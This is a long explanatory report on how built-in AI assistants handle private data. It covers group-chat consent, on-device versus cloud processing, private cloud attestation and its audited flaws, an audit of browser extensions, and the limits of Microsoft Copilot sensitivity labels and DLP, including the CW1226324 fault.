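The setting matters because one person can bring Meta's AI into a chat without the others' agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, explains that messages to Meta AI in a group chat are not end-to-end encrypted. A separate feature summarises chats by sending their text to Meta's servers, though Meta says it cannot view the messages there. Only the person who requests a summary has to opt in. The EFF also corrected a viral claim that Meta's AI could read all private chats unless people turned the setting on.

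By default, anyone in a WhatsApp chat can turn Advanced Chat Privacy on or off. The last person to change the setting decides, so it only resembles the any-objector rule. A group's administrator can reserve the setting for administrators, which turns it into an owner-decides rule. In a chat between two people, neither can lock it. WhatsApp therefore does not honour a refusal in the strict sense, because someone other than the person who refused can undo it.

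WhatsApp tells everyone in the chat when the setting changes, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to block others from exporting your WhatsApp chats and media*. People can then stop writing or ask for an explanation, which email correspondents cannot do when an assistant reads a thread. The EFF says the setting disables only some Meta AI features and that people can still take screenshots. WhatsApp could improve the setting for two-person chats by keeping it on until the person who turned it on agrees to turn it off.

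### Employers and employees

Employers have good reasons to decide for their staff. They provide the accounts and are usually responsible for the personal data in them. They may owe confidentiality to customers, and one employee's choice could breach it. They pay for the software and can normally tell people which tools to use. A team would also be hard to run if each person had different rules for shared notes.

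An employee can answer that the employer owns the account but is not the only party affected. Work messages can mention an illness or contain a complaint about a manager or a clumsy first draft, and an assistant makes all of them easier to search and summarise. Staff also depend on the employer, so their consent is rarely freely given. And the employer's interest in productivity does not explain why it needs AI on every message from every person.

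The claims of employers and staff conflict less when the employer refuses AI than when it adopts it. If an employer turns an assistant off, staff lose a convenience, or sometimes an aid they need because of a disability, but the assistant processes no more of their data. If the employer turns it on, staff who object lose privacy. Employers should therefore be free to refuse for everyone, with exceptions for disabled staff, while employees should be able to refuse features that mainly affect their own data. Shared records such as meeting notes need a joint decision.

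Microsoft lets administrators control by policy whether Windows saves snapshots for Recall, and the user still has to opt in, so in effect the stricter setting applies. Employees have less protection in Teams. An employer's policy can remove the AI controls from every meeting, but if the policy allows AI, an ordinary participant cannot refuse it for themselves.

Some institutions have refused on behalf of their staff. In April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office "strongly urged" administrators to disable Recall. According to GeekWire, the office described the feature's security, legal and privacy problems as "substantial and unacceptable".

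In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features, including writing and virtual assistants, on the devices it provides to members and staff. Its technical support desk said in an internal email, quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, that some features sent data to the cloud for tasks the device could handle itself. The desk was still assessing how much data reached the features' providers and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary, and the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) records no actual harm.

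The reasons are persuasive for an institution that handles confidential negotiations and letters from the public. People who write to a member have no say over which AI features run on the member's tablet, so the Parliament's refusal protects them too. But its administration made the choice for elected politicians, who are not its employees and may have wanted the tools. The administration also declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could have kept those that run only on the device.

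The ban did not apply to most third-party apps, according to Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*. For personal devices, the Parliament only advised members to review their AI settings. The Parliament's refusal does not cover a constituent's letter that a member reads on a private phone with an assistant switched on.

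## When data leaves the device

The European Parliament's concern about data going to the cloud applies to built-in assistants in general. Where a model runs determines who else could read the text it processes. Users rarely choose where it runs, and many products don't show them.

### Three places a model can run

In on-device processing, the model runs on the user's own machine. Otherwise it runs on a server. The operator of an ordinary cloud server can read the requests it handles, even if company rules forbid staff from doing so. A private cloud server uses hardware and software that together should stop even its operator from reading or keeping the data.

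| | User's device | Ordinary cloud server | Private cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the device | Nothing, as far as the model's own work goes | The prompt, with any mail, files or page text the software added | The same prompt, encrypted for particular servers |
| Who could read it | Anyone who controls the device, including malicious software | The operator, some of its suppliers, and anyone who breaks in | By design, only the user; in practice also anyone who defeats the protections |
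| What remains afterwards | Whatever the feature saves on the disk | Whatever the operator's policy allows, which can be months of history | Nothing, unless the service adds a memory |
| How an outsider can check | Watch the device's network traffic | Mostly by trusting the operator | Compare the server's signed statement with published software |

Text stored on a device can be exposed if the device is compromised, as the reported attack on Recall's snapshots suggests. In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for AI on Android phones. It should keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the operating system, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026).

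Encryption protects a request on its way to an ordinary server, but the server has to decrypt it before a model can answer. After that, the user depends on the operator's promises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why even an honest operator can have trouble keeping them. A software update can add a log that accidentally records users' text. During an outage, an engineer with emergency access may copy private data while trying to fix a server. A phone normally has no way to check which software a server is running, so nobody outside the company would notice either mistake. Apple wrote this to introduce its own alternative, but the problems are common to any large service.

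### Routing and the "AI Mode" button

Many products process data in more than one of these places and choose between them for each request. Apple Intelligence handles simpler requests on the device and sends harder ones to Apple's private cloud. Since June 2026 it has sent some of the most demanding work to servers in Google's data centres. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes five new models in a three-tier privacy arrangement. Siri appears to the user as a single assistant wherever a request is processed.

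The requests sent furthest from the device may also reveal the most about the user. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years in order to carry out tasks across several apps. Setting a timer needs none of that data, and a phone can do it on its own.

The "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends every query to Google's servers and never uses the 4 GB model that Chrome keeps on the disk. A person who knows about that model could easily assume that the button uses it. That Privacy Guy adds that the features that do run locally, such as suggestions for grouping tabs, are in menus that most people never open. Hanff considers the label deceptive because it doesn't mention Google's servers and because users can't choose between local and cloud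 AI.

He did not test what users believe, so the size of the misunderstanding is unknown. It matters less for ordinary searches, since questions typed into the address bar usually go to a search engine anyway. The harm is greater if someone pastes in a paragraph from a medical letter because they think it will stay on the computer. A short line beside the button saying that queries go to Google would prevent this and take almost no effort to add.

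Google has a private cloud called Private AI Compute. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two Pixel features that use it: Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries in the Recorder app. But Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that many other Gemini features on Android run on the same infrastructure as the rest of Google's products, so users can't assume that a given Gemini feature uses the private cloud. Pixel owners can see requests to Private AI Compute in a network log in the settings, but only after the phone has sent them.

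### Websites that use Chrome's local model

Websites, rather than the browser's maker or the user, sometimes control local processing. Chrome's Prompt API, a programming interface, lets websites give instructions to the local model (Google, *The Prompt API*, 2025). A news site could use it to answer questions about an article, or a shop to sort customers' reviews. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) announced that the interface would arrive in Chrome 148 "enabled for all users". Mozilla opposed it, while the notice described web developers as strongly positive.

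*The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security vendor TrendAI, warns that any website with a secure connection can run the model without a consent prompt, a usage indicator or a limit on how often. However, according to MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, a site can start a session only if the user has recently interacted with the page. Google's documentation adds that only the site itself can use the interface by default, so an embedded advertisement from another company needs the site's permission. These conditions stop a page from starting the model as soon as it loads, but they don't amount to consent, because someone who clicks to close a banner has interacted with the page without agreeing to any AI.

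The local model adds a real but limited privacy risk. A site has to supply the text, pictures or sound for the model to analyse, so it doesn't gain access to the user's other tabs or files. It could already send anything typed on its pages to its own server. The local model makes analysis cheaper for the site, because the user's computer does the work, and harder to notice. In one of Google's examples, a page uses the model to check whether a post is about pottery and gets back "true" or "false". A site could secretly check whether a message mentions an illness in the same way and send only the result to its server, so someone monitoring the traffic would not see the message leave.

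Turning off the local model can also cause data to leave the device. MDN suggests that a site that finds no usable model can fall back on a cloud AI service, so a user who refuses on-device AI to protect their privacy might cause the site to send the same text to a server. This could also happen on older computers that can't run the model, because Google requires either a graphics chip with more than 4 GB of memory or a machine with at least 16 GB of memory and four processor cores. Instead of turning off the model entirely, administrators can set a policy that blocks websites from using it but leaves Chrome's own local features running.

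### An audit of ten browser extensions

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded what AI assistants in a browser send to servers. They studied extensions, which users install themselves, rather than assistants built into a browser or operating system. They chose the ten most popular Chrome extensions that could answer beside search results, chat about any web page and summarise it. The most popular was Sider, with 4 million installations. The least popular was Copilot: AI Assistant, with 30,000, which is separate from the Copilot built into Windows and Office.

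The researchers ran Chrome on a dedicated laptop and routed its traffic through mitmproxy, a program that sits between a browser and the internet. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so they made Chrome trust mitmproxy's certificate, which let the program decrypt and record everything. Each experiment began with a new browser profile and, where the extension allowed it, a new account.

They then visited 20 websites with each extension, for a total of 200 tests. Ten sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia. The other ten showed private information or were otherwise sensitive, and included Gmail, a university health portal, the bank Chase and the US tax authority. On each site they opened a page, asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question about something on the page. They logged in with their own accounts, so the private pages were real.

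None of the ten extensions processed requests entirely on the user's computer. Nine sent them to their makers' servers, which could pass them on to a model company such as OpenAI. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted ChatGPT's servers directly from the browser. The paper calls this "client-side", but the text still left the computer. Two extensions, Sider and Copilot, produced answers automatically whenever the user ran a web search. None of the ten tracked scrolling or clicks when the user wasn't using the extension.

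Many extensions sent far more than the user's question. Harpa collected the full code of the page on all 20 sites, and Merlin, MaxAI, Monica and ChatGPT for Google also extracted page content on every one. Together they collected medical records, students' grades and whole email threads. Merlin was the only extension to record what people typed into forms, including a social security number entered on the tax authority's refund page. Answers about some sites, such as Chase and Tinder, lacked details, but the researchers attribute this to the extensions failing to capture parts of the page, not to a safeguard.

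Some data also went to other companies. Merlin sent the user's exact question to Google Analytics, a service for measuring how people use websites and apps, and both Merlin and Sider sent it identifiers for the user and chat. TinaMind sent similar identifiers to another Google address, where Google could link them to a person's activity on its own sites. Harpa and MaxAI shared page addresses with Mixpanel, another analytics firm. Harpa also stored every past conversation in the browser and sent the full history with each new question, although its page in Chrome's extension store said it did not collect user data.

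Two designs avoided the worst of this. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's server then fetched the page. The server was not logged in as the user, so it could not see private pages, which protected them but also prevented it from summarising emails. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website.

In 40 further experiments, the researchers tested whether the extensions built profiles of users. They invented a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding, and revealed his traits by searching, browsing ten web pages, or summarising the same pages. In control experiments, they revealed none of his traits. They then asked each assistant yes-or-no questions about his location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and asked it to suggest holidays. They repeated every prompt three times and used the majority answer.

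After the searches, Sider, Monica, Copilot and ChatGPT for Google answered "yes" on all five traits and suggested riding, even in a new tab. In the control, Sider and Monica had already answered "yes" on age and interests without any hints, so only their answers on location, gender and wealth suggest profiling. After browsing alone, only Merlin and MaxAI gave new answers about any trait. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no profiling of the five traits.

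Captured traffic is strong evidence of what left the laptop, but it cannot show what the servers kept. The paper's legal conclusions are also weaker than its measurements. It says that collecting health records clearly violated HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, but HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and the developer of an extension that a patient installs may be none of these.

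The figures do not apply directly to Gemini in Chrome or Copilot in Edge, whose makers also control the browser and have different terms and commercial interests. A server-based assistant must still receive a private page to summarise it, but its maker can decide whether to include form fields, ask the user first or share data with an analytics company.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute, step by step

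When a page has to leave the device, private cloud processing sends it to a server meant to be as trustworthy as the device. This depends on remote attestation. When the server starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key held in the chip. Any change to the measured software changes the fingerprint, so the device can compare it with a list of approved versions before sending anything.

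Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. It presents a single-use credential that proves the request is genuine but does not identify the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, the system that distributes work, offers a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person towards a server that an attacker controls.
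3. The phone checks each server's certificate and measurement. It rejects any server whose software does not appear in a public log of Apple's releases.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. Other equipment in the data centre handles the message without being able to open it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the request. It also creates new encryption keys for its disk at every restart and does not save the old ones, so anything it wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable.

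Apple built the servers without the tools that engineers normally use to log in remotely and inspect them. The servers also have no general logging system and can send out only measurements and records that Apple has specified in advance. The staff who run the service therefore have no approved way to see a user's text, even in an emergency.

The public log allows outsiders to check these claims. If Apple removed an entry, outsiders could detect it, and Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry so that researchers can look for flaws. It also provides tools for running a version of the software on a Mac, and pays for important discoveries. However, the promise gives Apple up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, so phones may use a version before outsiders can examine it. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to analyse much of the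 system in compiled form.

The security firm Trail of Bits judged Apple's announced design "far better than many other existing designs". It also noted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple can keep its promise to retain no data only if it uses the system to answer requests and not to train models, since training retains some information from the data. Apple's description mentioned only answering requests.

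In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the system's requirements are unchanged, that only Apple approves the software, and that Apple keeps a ledger of the machines that nobody can secretly edit. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent makers, so a flaw in one maker's hardware should not be enough to fake it. Google Cloud says the two companies also developed open-source software for the host machines.

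The new system did not start with all of these protections. Apple said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer, and planned to publish further technical detail and update its research programme later in the year. People who used the preview therefore had to rely on Apple's word more than the finished design requires.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced its private cloud in November 2025. As in Apple's system, requests pass through an outside relay and carry anonymous tokens, and staff cannot log in to the servers that process them. Google's own chips run the models, while the other servers use an AMD technology that encrypts their memory and isolates it from the host machine.

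The main difference is that an iPhone checks the server's attestation itself, while a phone using Google's system relies on Google to check it. The iPhone compares the server's measurement with a public log. In Google's system, the phone has a public key, and an internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts messages for a server only if another internal service, Borg Prime, has checked the server's attestation and issued a token.

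Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google published fingerprints of the server programs in a ledger. A fingerprint lets someone confirm that two files are identical but does not reveal what a program does. At launch, outsiders could verify less than they could with Apple's design. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future versions and to make more of the code available.

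Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 person-days of work by ten consultants, who did not examine the AMD platform or the phone apps. Their most notable findings included ways to overload parts of the service and a weakness in the relay, where the timing of messages might identify a user under certain conditions. They considered the timing attack hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a query to a person, and that it was working on the overload problems.

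Google promises in its technical brief that user data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". The reviewers found strong protection against a rogue employee, but said that Google as an organisation could still expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. They considered this unavoidable, because a model has to work on readable text and whoever designs the chips could add a way to extract it. Methods that compute on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI.

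This limit also applies to Apple's own chips. Publishing the software makes some kinds of misuse easier to detect, so Google should not publish less just because it cannot rule out misuse completely.

Private cloud processing can also retain data. The 2025 version of Google's Private AI Compute discarded data when a session ended. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) described a persistent memory layer that works across a person's devices. Pogorelec (2026) reports it as a plan in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Even if well protected, such a memory could trouble someone who accepted the service because it kept no data after a session. It would also give attackers stored information to target, where previously there were only requests in progress.

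### Meta's Private Processing and what its reviewers found

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages and suggest wording without Meta reading them. A phone first obtains anonymous credentials, then connects through a relay that hides its address. It checks the server's attestation before sending any messages, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). NCC Group's *Public report Meta WhatsApp message summarization service* explains that outside companies do two of the sensitive jobs, with Fastly running the relay and Cloudflare keeping the log of approved software. Meta would need another company's help, or a flaw to exploit, to alter the log without being noticed.

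NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's Private Processing system, and Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks. NCC Group listed 21 issues and Trail of Bits listed 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The total of 49 overstates the danger because Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) classes 12 of its 28 issues as informational, though it rates eight as high severity.

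Several of the serious flaws would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked correct. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four:

- The server loaded some settings after its hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious employee could have used them to load extra code that copied every message.
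- The measurement also left out tables that describe the server's hardware. Someone controlling the host machine could have invented a device with access to the protected memory.
- The phone believed the server's own report of which AMD security updates it had installed. An attacker could have used outdated, vulnerable firmware and lied about it.
- The attestation contained nothing that tied it to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

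Meta fixed these problems before launch. It now restricts the settings, verifies the hardware tables, checks update levels against a certificate from AMD, and includes a fresh random value from the phone in each attestation. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but that other companies are likely to repeat these mistakes.

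The review is reassuring about Meta's fixes, but less so about private clouds that have had less scrutiny. Meta's design looked sound on paper, and its flaws were in details that even an expert reading the company's description would not have found. Full outside verification also remained difficult. Researchers need to be able to rebuild the server software from its source to confirm that the published version matches, and Trail of Bits says Meta had made progress on this but had not fully achieved it.

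### Physical attacks on secure hardware

In 2025, academic researchers published attacks in which someone who can open a server tampers with the connection between its processor and memory chips. Some of these attacks could extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let a fake server pass for a genuine one. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not meant to resist attackers with this kind of physical access.

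That reply describes the products fairly, but it shifts the burden to the companies that build private clouds with them. Trail of Bits says Meta had to add controls over which processors its system would trust. Without those controls, a genuine AMD chip in an attacker's own building might pass the check. Meta also records the identities of its approved machines in an outside log.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of one of its servers. It photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre, with an outside observer present. An attacker who still compromises a server could read some people's requests, but because requests are distributed randomly, they should not easily be able to target a particular person, such as a politician. According to its brief, Google relies on guarded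 data centres, encrypted memory and the relay that separates requests from identities.

These measures make it harder, but not impossible, to steal data or target a particular user. For most users, the risk from a physical attack is probably much smaller than the risk of sending the same text to an ordinary server. A journalist or negotiator with powerful opponents may reasonably judge the risk differently and keep the work on the device.

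### What attestation proves

A valid attestation is evidence that a server with genuine hardware loaded a particular version of some software. It doesn't guarantee that the software is free of faults, and Meta's case shows that it may not cover settings loaded later. If the approved software has a memory feature or sends data to another service, the attestation will still be valid. Someone still has to read the code and explain to people in plain terms what it does.

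Attestation also cannot show that the user agreed to let their data leave the device. Suppose a person has asked an assistant to keep their mail on the laptop, and an update starts sending difficult requests to a private cloud. The software would have violated that person's choice even if every server passed its check and deleted every message within seconds. Attestation cannot show that the people who wrote the messages agreed, either.

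Whether private cloud processing respects a person's wishes depends on why they object. Someone worried that company staff will read their mail, or that it will be used for training, loses little if the server works as described, but private cloud processing doesn't address an objection to any copy leaving the machine or to AI processing itself. Makers should therefore offer "on this device only" as a separate choice, even if some features then stop working, because a single switch for both the device and the private cloud decides for the user that the two are equivalent.

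### Regional boundaries and outside model suppliers

Some organisations care more about which country a server is in and which companies are involved than about how the server works. A regional boundary is a promise to store and process data within a certain area, such as the EU. It can simplify compliance with the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. But the operator of an ordinary server can read a prompt whether the server is in Frankfurt or Virginia, and US authorities can in some cases order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. A private cloud reduces the risk from such orders, because a company that keeps no readable copy has little to hand over, but the servers may be in another region.

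A boundary may also cover only part of a request, as with the Bing queries that fall outside Microsoft's EU commitment. An organisation has to check each service a request passes through, including any outside supplier of the model.

An outside supplier may develop a model without running it, or own the servers without controlling their software. Siri's new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and some run in Google's data centres, but Apple controls the software and designed it to keep Google from reading the requests. Apple's executives told reporters that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. In the extensions that Vekaria and colleagues studied, by contrast, a user's text could pass in readable form through the extension maker's server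 to a separate model company.

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how adding a supplier can affect a promise about where data is processed. Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in September 2025. At first, Anthropic's models ran outside Microsoft's environment and under Anthropic's terms, and administrators had to opt in. In January 2026, Anthropic became a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract and instructions. Microsoft then turned the models on by default for most business customers, but kept them off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association.

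At that time Anthropic's models fell outside Microsoft's EU data boundary, and they were off by default for administrators in both Dublin and London. An administrator in Dublin who turned them on, perhaps only to get better answers, also gave up the regional commitment for the prompts those models handled. In either city, the employees typing the prompts would normally have had no say. Suppliers and hosting arrangements can change while the Copilot button stays the same, so an organisation that depends on a boundary needs to recheck it whenever Microsoft adds a model.

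## Labels and rules that mark content as off limits

An organisation may accept where its assistant runs but still want to keep some material out of it. A law firm, for example, might let Copilot summarise meeting notes but not a client's merger papers. Turning Copilot off would also stop it summarising the notes, so the firm labels the papers and relies on software to act on the label.

In Microsoft 365 the mark is usually a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" attached to a file or message. The label may do nothing by itself. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises checking which rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention (DLP) policy covers Copilot before telling the legal department that Copilot cannot read a file. A DLP policy is an administrator's rule that stops software from processing or sharing marked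 content. Typing "do not summarise" at the top of the file is weaker, because nothing forces the model to comply.

### How Copilot finds a file

When someone asks a question, Copilot searches indexes that Microsoft's software builds in advance instead of reading through every file. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* describes two of these indexes. The Microsoft Search index holds details about each document, including its title, and the semantic index helps match a question to relevant content. A new document can take an unpredictable amount of time to reach the semantic index.

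Copilot searches these indexes, leaves out anything the user doesn't have permission to open, and adds text from the remaining items to the prompt. Labels and DLP policies mostly work by stopping Copilot from taking that text. Copilot has already found the file by then, so it can still name the file and link to it. Titles stay searchable even if the file is encrypted, and Practical 365 warns against putting a phrase such as "downsizing plan" in a title.

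Blocking a document's text does not stop Copilot from answering. When Practical 365 asked for a summary of a protected document, Copilot offered "a general overview" based on the model's knowledge and the web. None of the main strategies Copilot listed were in the document, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the company's own.

### Permission to open and permission to process

A person's right to access a file is separate from an AI system's permission to process its contents. A personnel officer needs to open medical notes, for instance, but the employer may not want any AI to summarise them.

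Microsoft uses two usage rights, VIEW and EXTRACT, to separate a person's access to an encrypted file from Copilot's. EXTRACT is the right to copy text, and Copilot needs it to use the content. According to Microsoft, someone with VIEW but not EXTRACT can read a document, but Copilot can only offer a link to it. Emails marked "Do Not Forward" withhold EXTRACT, while emails marked "Encrypt-Only" grant it. "Editor", the default permission level when an administrator sets up encryption for a label, also grants it, so Copilot can still summarise files encrypted with that setting.

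Whoever encrypts a file always keeps the EXTRACT right, so Copilot can use people's own encrypted messages when answering their prompts, whatever limits they set for others. A DLP policy can prevent this because it excludes items by label, whether or not they are encrypted.

Access rights are often wider than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts worry about how much employees already have permission to see. A salary spreadsheet shared company-wide by mistake might go unnoticed for years, until an assistant can find it when someone asks a simple question. The company needs to correct the access rights if staff should not be able to open the spreadsheet, or limit processing if some staff need it but no AI should use it.

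### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Microsoft had only recently extended data loss prevention (DLP) policies for Copilot to labelled emails, in a rollout planned for June to September 2025, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025). In January 2026, customers found Copilot Chat summarising confidential emails in their Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite the labels and a policy that should have excluded them. The fault did not appear to affect other folders. Microsoft said access rights still held, even though this limit on processing had failed.

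Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw the company's alerts, reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. A week later the alerts gave 21 January as the start date, but The Stack considered it unclear whether the fault began then or was first reported by customers then.

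The first alert described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". It got little attention until the news site BleepingComputer covered the fault two weeks later. In a fuller description quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, Microsoft acknowledged that the emails carried a sensitivity label and that a DLP policy was in place.

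The fix was reaching customers by 10 February. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout and expected to finish it by its next update, due on 24 February. It then told The Stack that it had deployed the change worldwide for business customers. Petri noted that Microsoft had not confirmed how many customers the fault affected. Office365ITPros called for a public report on the cause, since the fault might have existed from the start or come from a later change.

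Tony Redmond, who leads the *Office 365 for IT Pros* ebook, tested the policy by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asking Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. Microsoft's fix had already reached his organisation, so the test shows only that the policy worked after the repair. One message also cannot show that the policy works in every folder. Redmond pointed out that Sent Items seems an easy place for Microsoft to have checked before release, since confidential messages end up there.

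The policy's failure was particularly bad in these two folders because they mainly hold messages that the user wrote, and users keep the EXTRACT right over anything they encrypt themselves. Withholding EXTRACT would not have stopped Copilot there, so organisations depended on the DLP policy.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's statement, which The Stack published in full, said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see".

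Microsoft says that, even with the fault, Copilot used only what each person could already open. This is a good answer to one kind of complaint, such as a manager's worry that a colleague used Copilot to read her draft email about dismissing him. The published reports do not contradict Microsoft's account.

The answer does not help an organisation that had refused AI processing. Suppose a law firm promised a client that no AI would process emails about a merger. If Copilot summarised those emails for the lawyer who wrote them, the firm would break its promise, even though the lawyer was entitled to read the emails and nobody else saw the summary. The summary is also a new copy of confidential information. Copilot Chat logs its answers, and the lawyer could paste one into an unlabelled document.

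TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that threads in Sent Items and Drafts presumably include incoming messages, so other people's words may have been exposed too.

Microsoft concedes part of this in its statement, saying that Copilot should exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended. But it also says that "data protection policies remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its own advisory. The policies may have remained in place, but Copilot did not apply them to two folders. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, accepts that users saw only what they had permission to see and still calls the incident a failure of policy enforcement.

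### One label, different results

A DLP policy for Copilot has gaps even when it works as designed. According to Microsoft, it covers emails only if they were sent on or after 1 January 2025, and it does not cover calendar invitations. It cannot scan files that users upload directly into a prompt. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

The policy at first covered only files stored in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive services. Microsoft planned to extend it to labelled Office files stored anywhere, including on a local disk, from mid-April 2026 (Microsoft, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). Microsoft revised the timetable again in June, according to itelio's copy of the notice.

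Administrators can also add a setting to the label itself that stops Office programs from sending a file's text to Copilot and other services that analyse content. The normal settings pages do not show it, so administrators can turn it on only with commands in PowerShell, a tool for managing Microsoft systems. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that the setting appeared in mid-2024 and originally blocked only some of these services. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would block all of them in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. By October the wider block applied automatically to existing labels on supported versions, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026).

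Blocking these services disables features such as suggested replies and text predictions, according to Office365ITPros. The older version of Outlook also loses its checks for possible DLP violations, so a setting meant to protect confidential text can disable a warning that helps protect it.

The same label can have different effects in different programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Practical 365, the setting excluded content from Copilot in Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint but left it available in Teams and in browser chat. When Practical 365 tested this, browser chat could find the labelled files but could not use their text. This was more protection than Microsoft had promised, but relying on the extra protection is risky because Microsoft could remove it without changing its documentation.

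Microsoft lists other exceptions. Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. A label on a whole team or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it, so a file on a "Confidential" site may have no label. In Edge, Copilot can use encrypted content from the active tab even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the organisation also uses DLP in the browser.

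Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, is a more serious exception. A DLP policy cannot stop it from summarising labelled files. It checks the access rights of the person asking but not those of other channel members, so its answer may summarise a document that some of them have no right to open. Microsoft's defence of the Copilot Chat fault was that nobody saw anything new, which would not apply here. The software warns the person asking that the answer may reveal content other members cannot open, and administrators can turn the agent off.

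Rules based on labels also miss unlabelled content. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another of its assistants, if they are already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

Another new option lets administrators stop Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the organisation (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). It could give outside correspondents some protection that they cannot arrange for themselves, but it is off by default.

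### Hiding whole sites from Copilot

An organisation can also use Restricted Content Discovery to keep Copilot from finding files. This hides a SharePoint site, where a team keeps shared files, from Copilot and organisation-wide search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says that the setting leaves access rights unchanged. People are less likely to come across a file that someone shared too widely, but anyone who knows where it is can still open it.

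At first, people could still find files on a hidden site if they owned them or had used them recently. Microsoft's *MC1427972* (2026) announced that, from late July, recently used files from these sites would no longer appear in Copilot or search. Microsoft also removed Copilot's buttons from hidden sites.

Administrators cannot apply the setting to OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files. It also does not stop Copilot from summarising a document that someone has open in Word. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting can need over a week to take full effect, a long delay for an administrator responding to a leak. Microsoft also warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers less accurate and complete.

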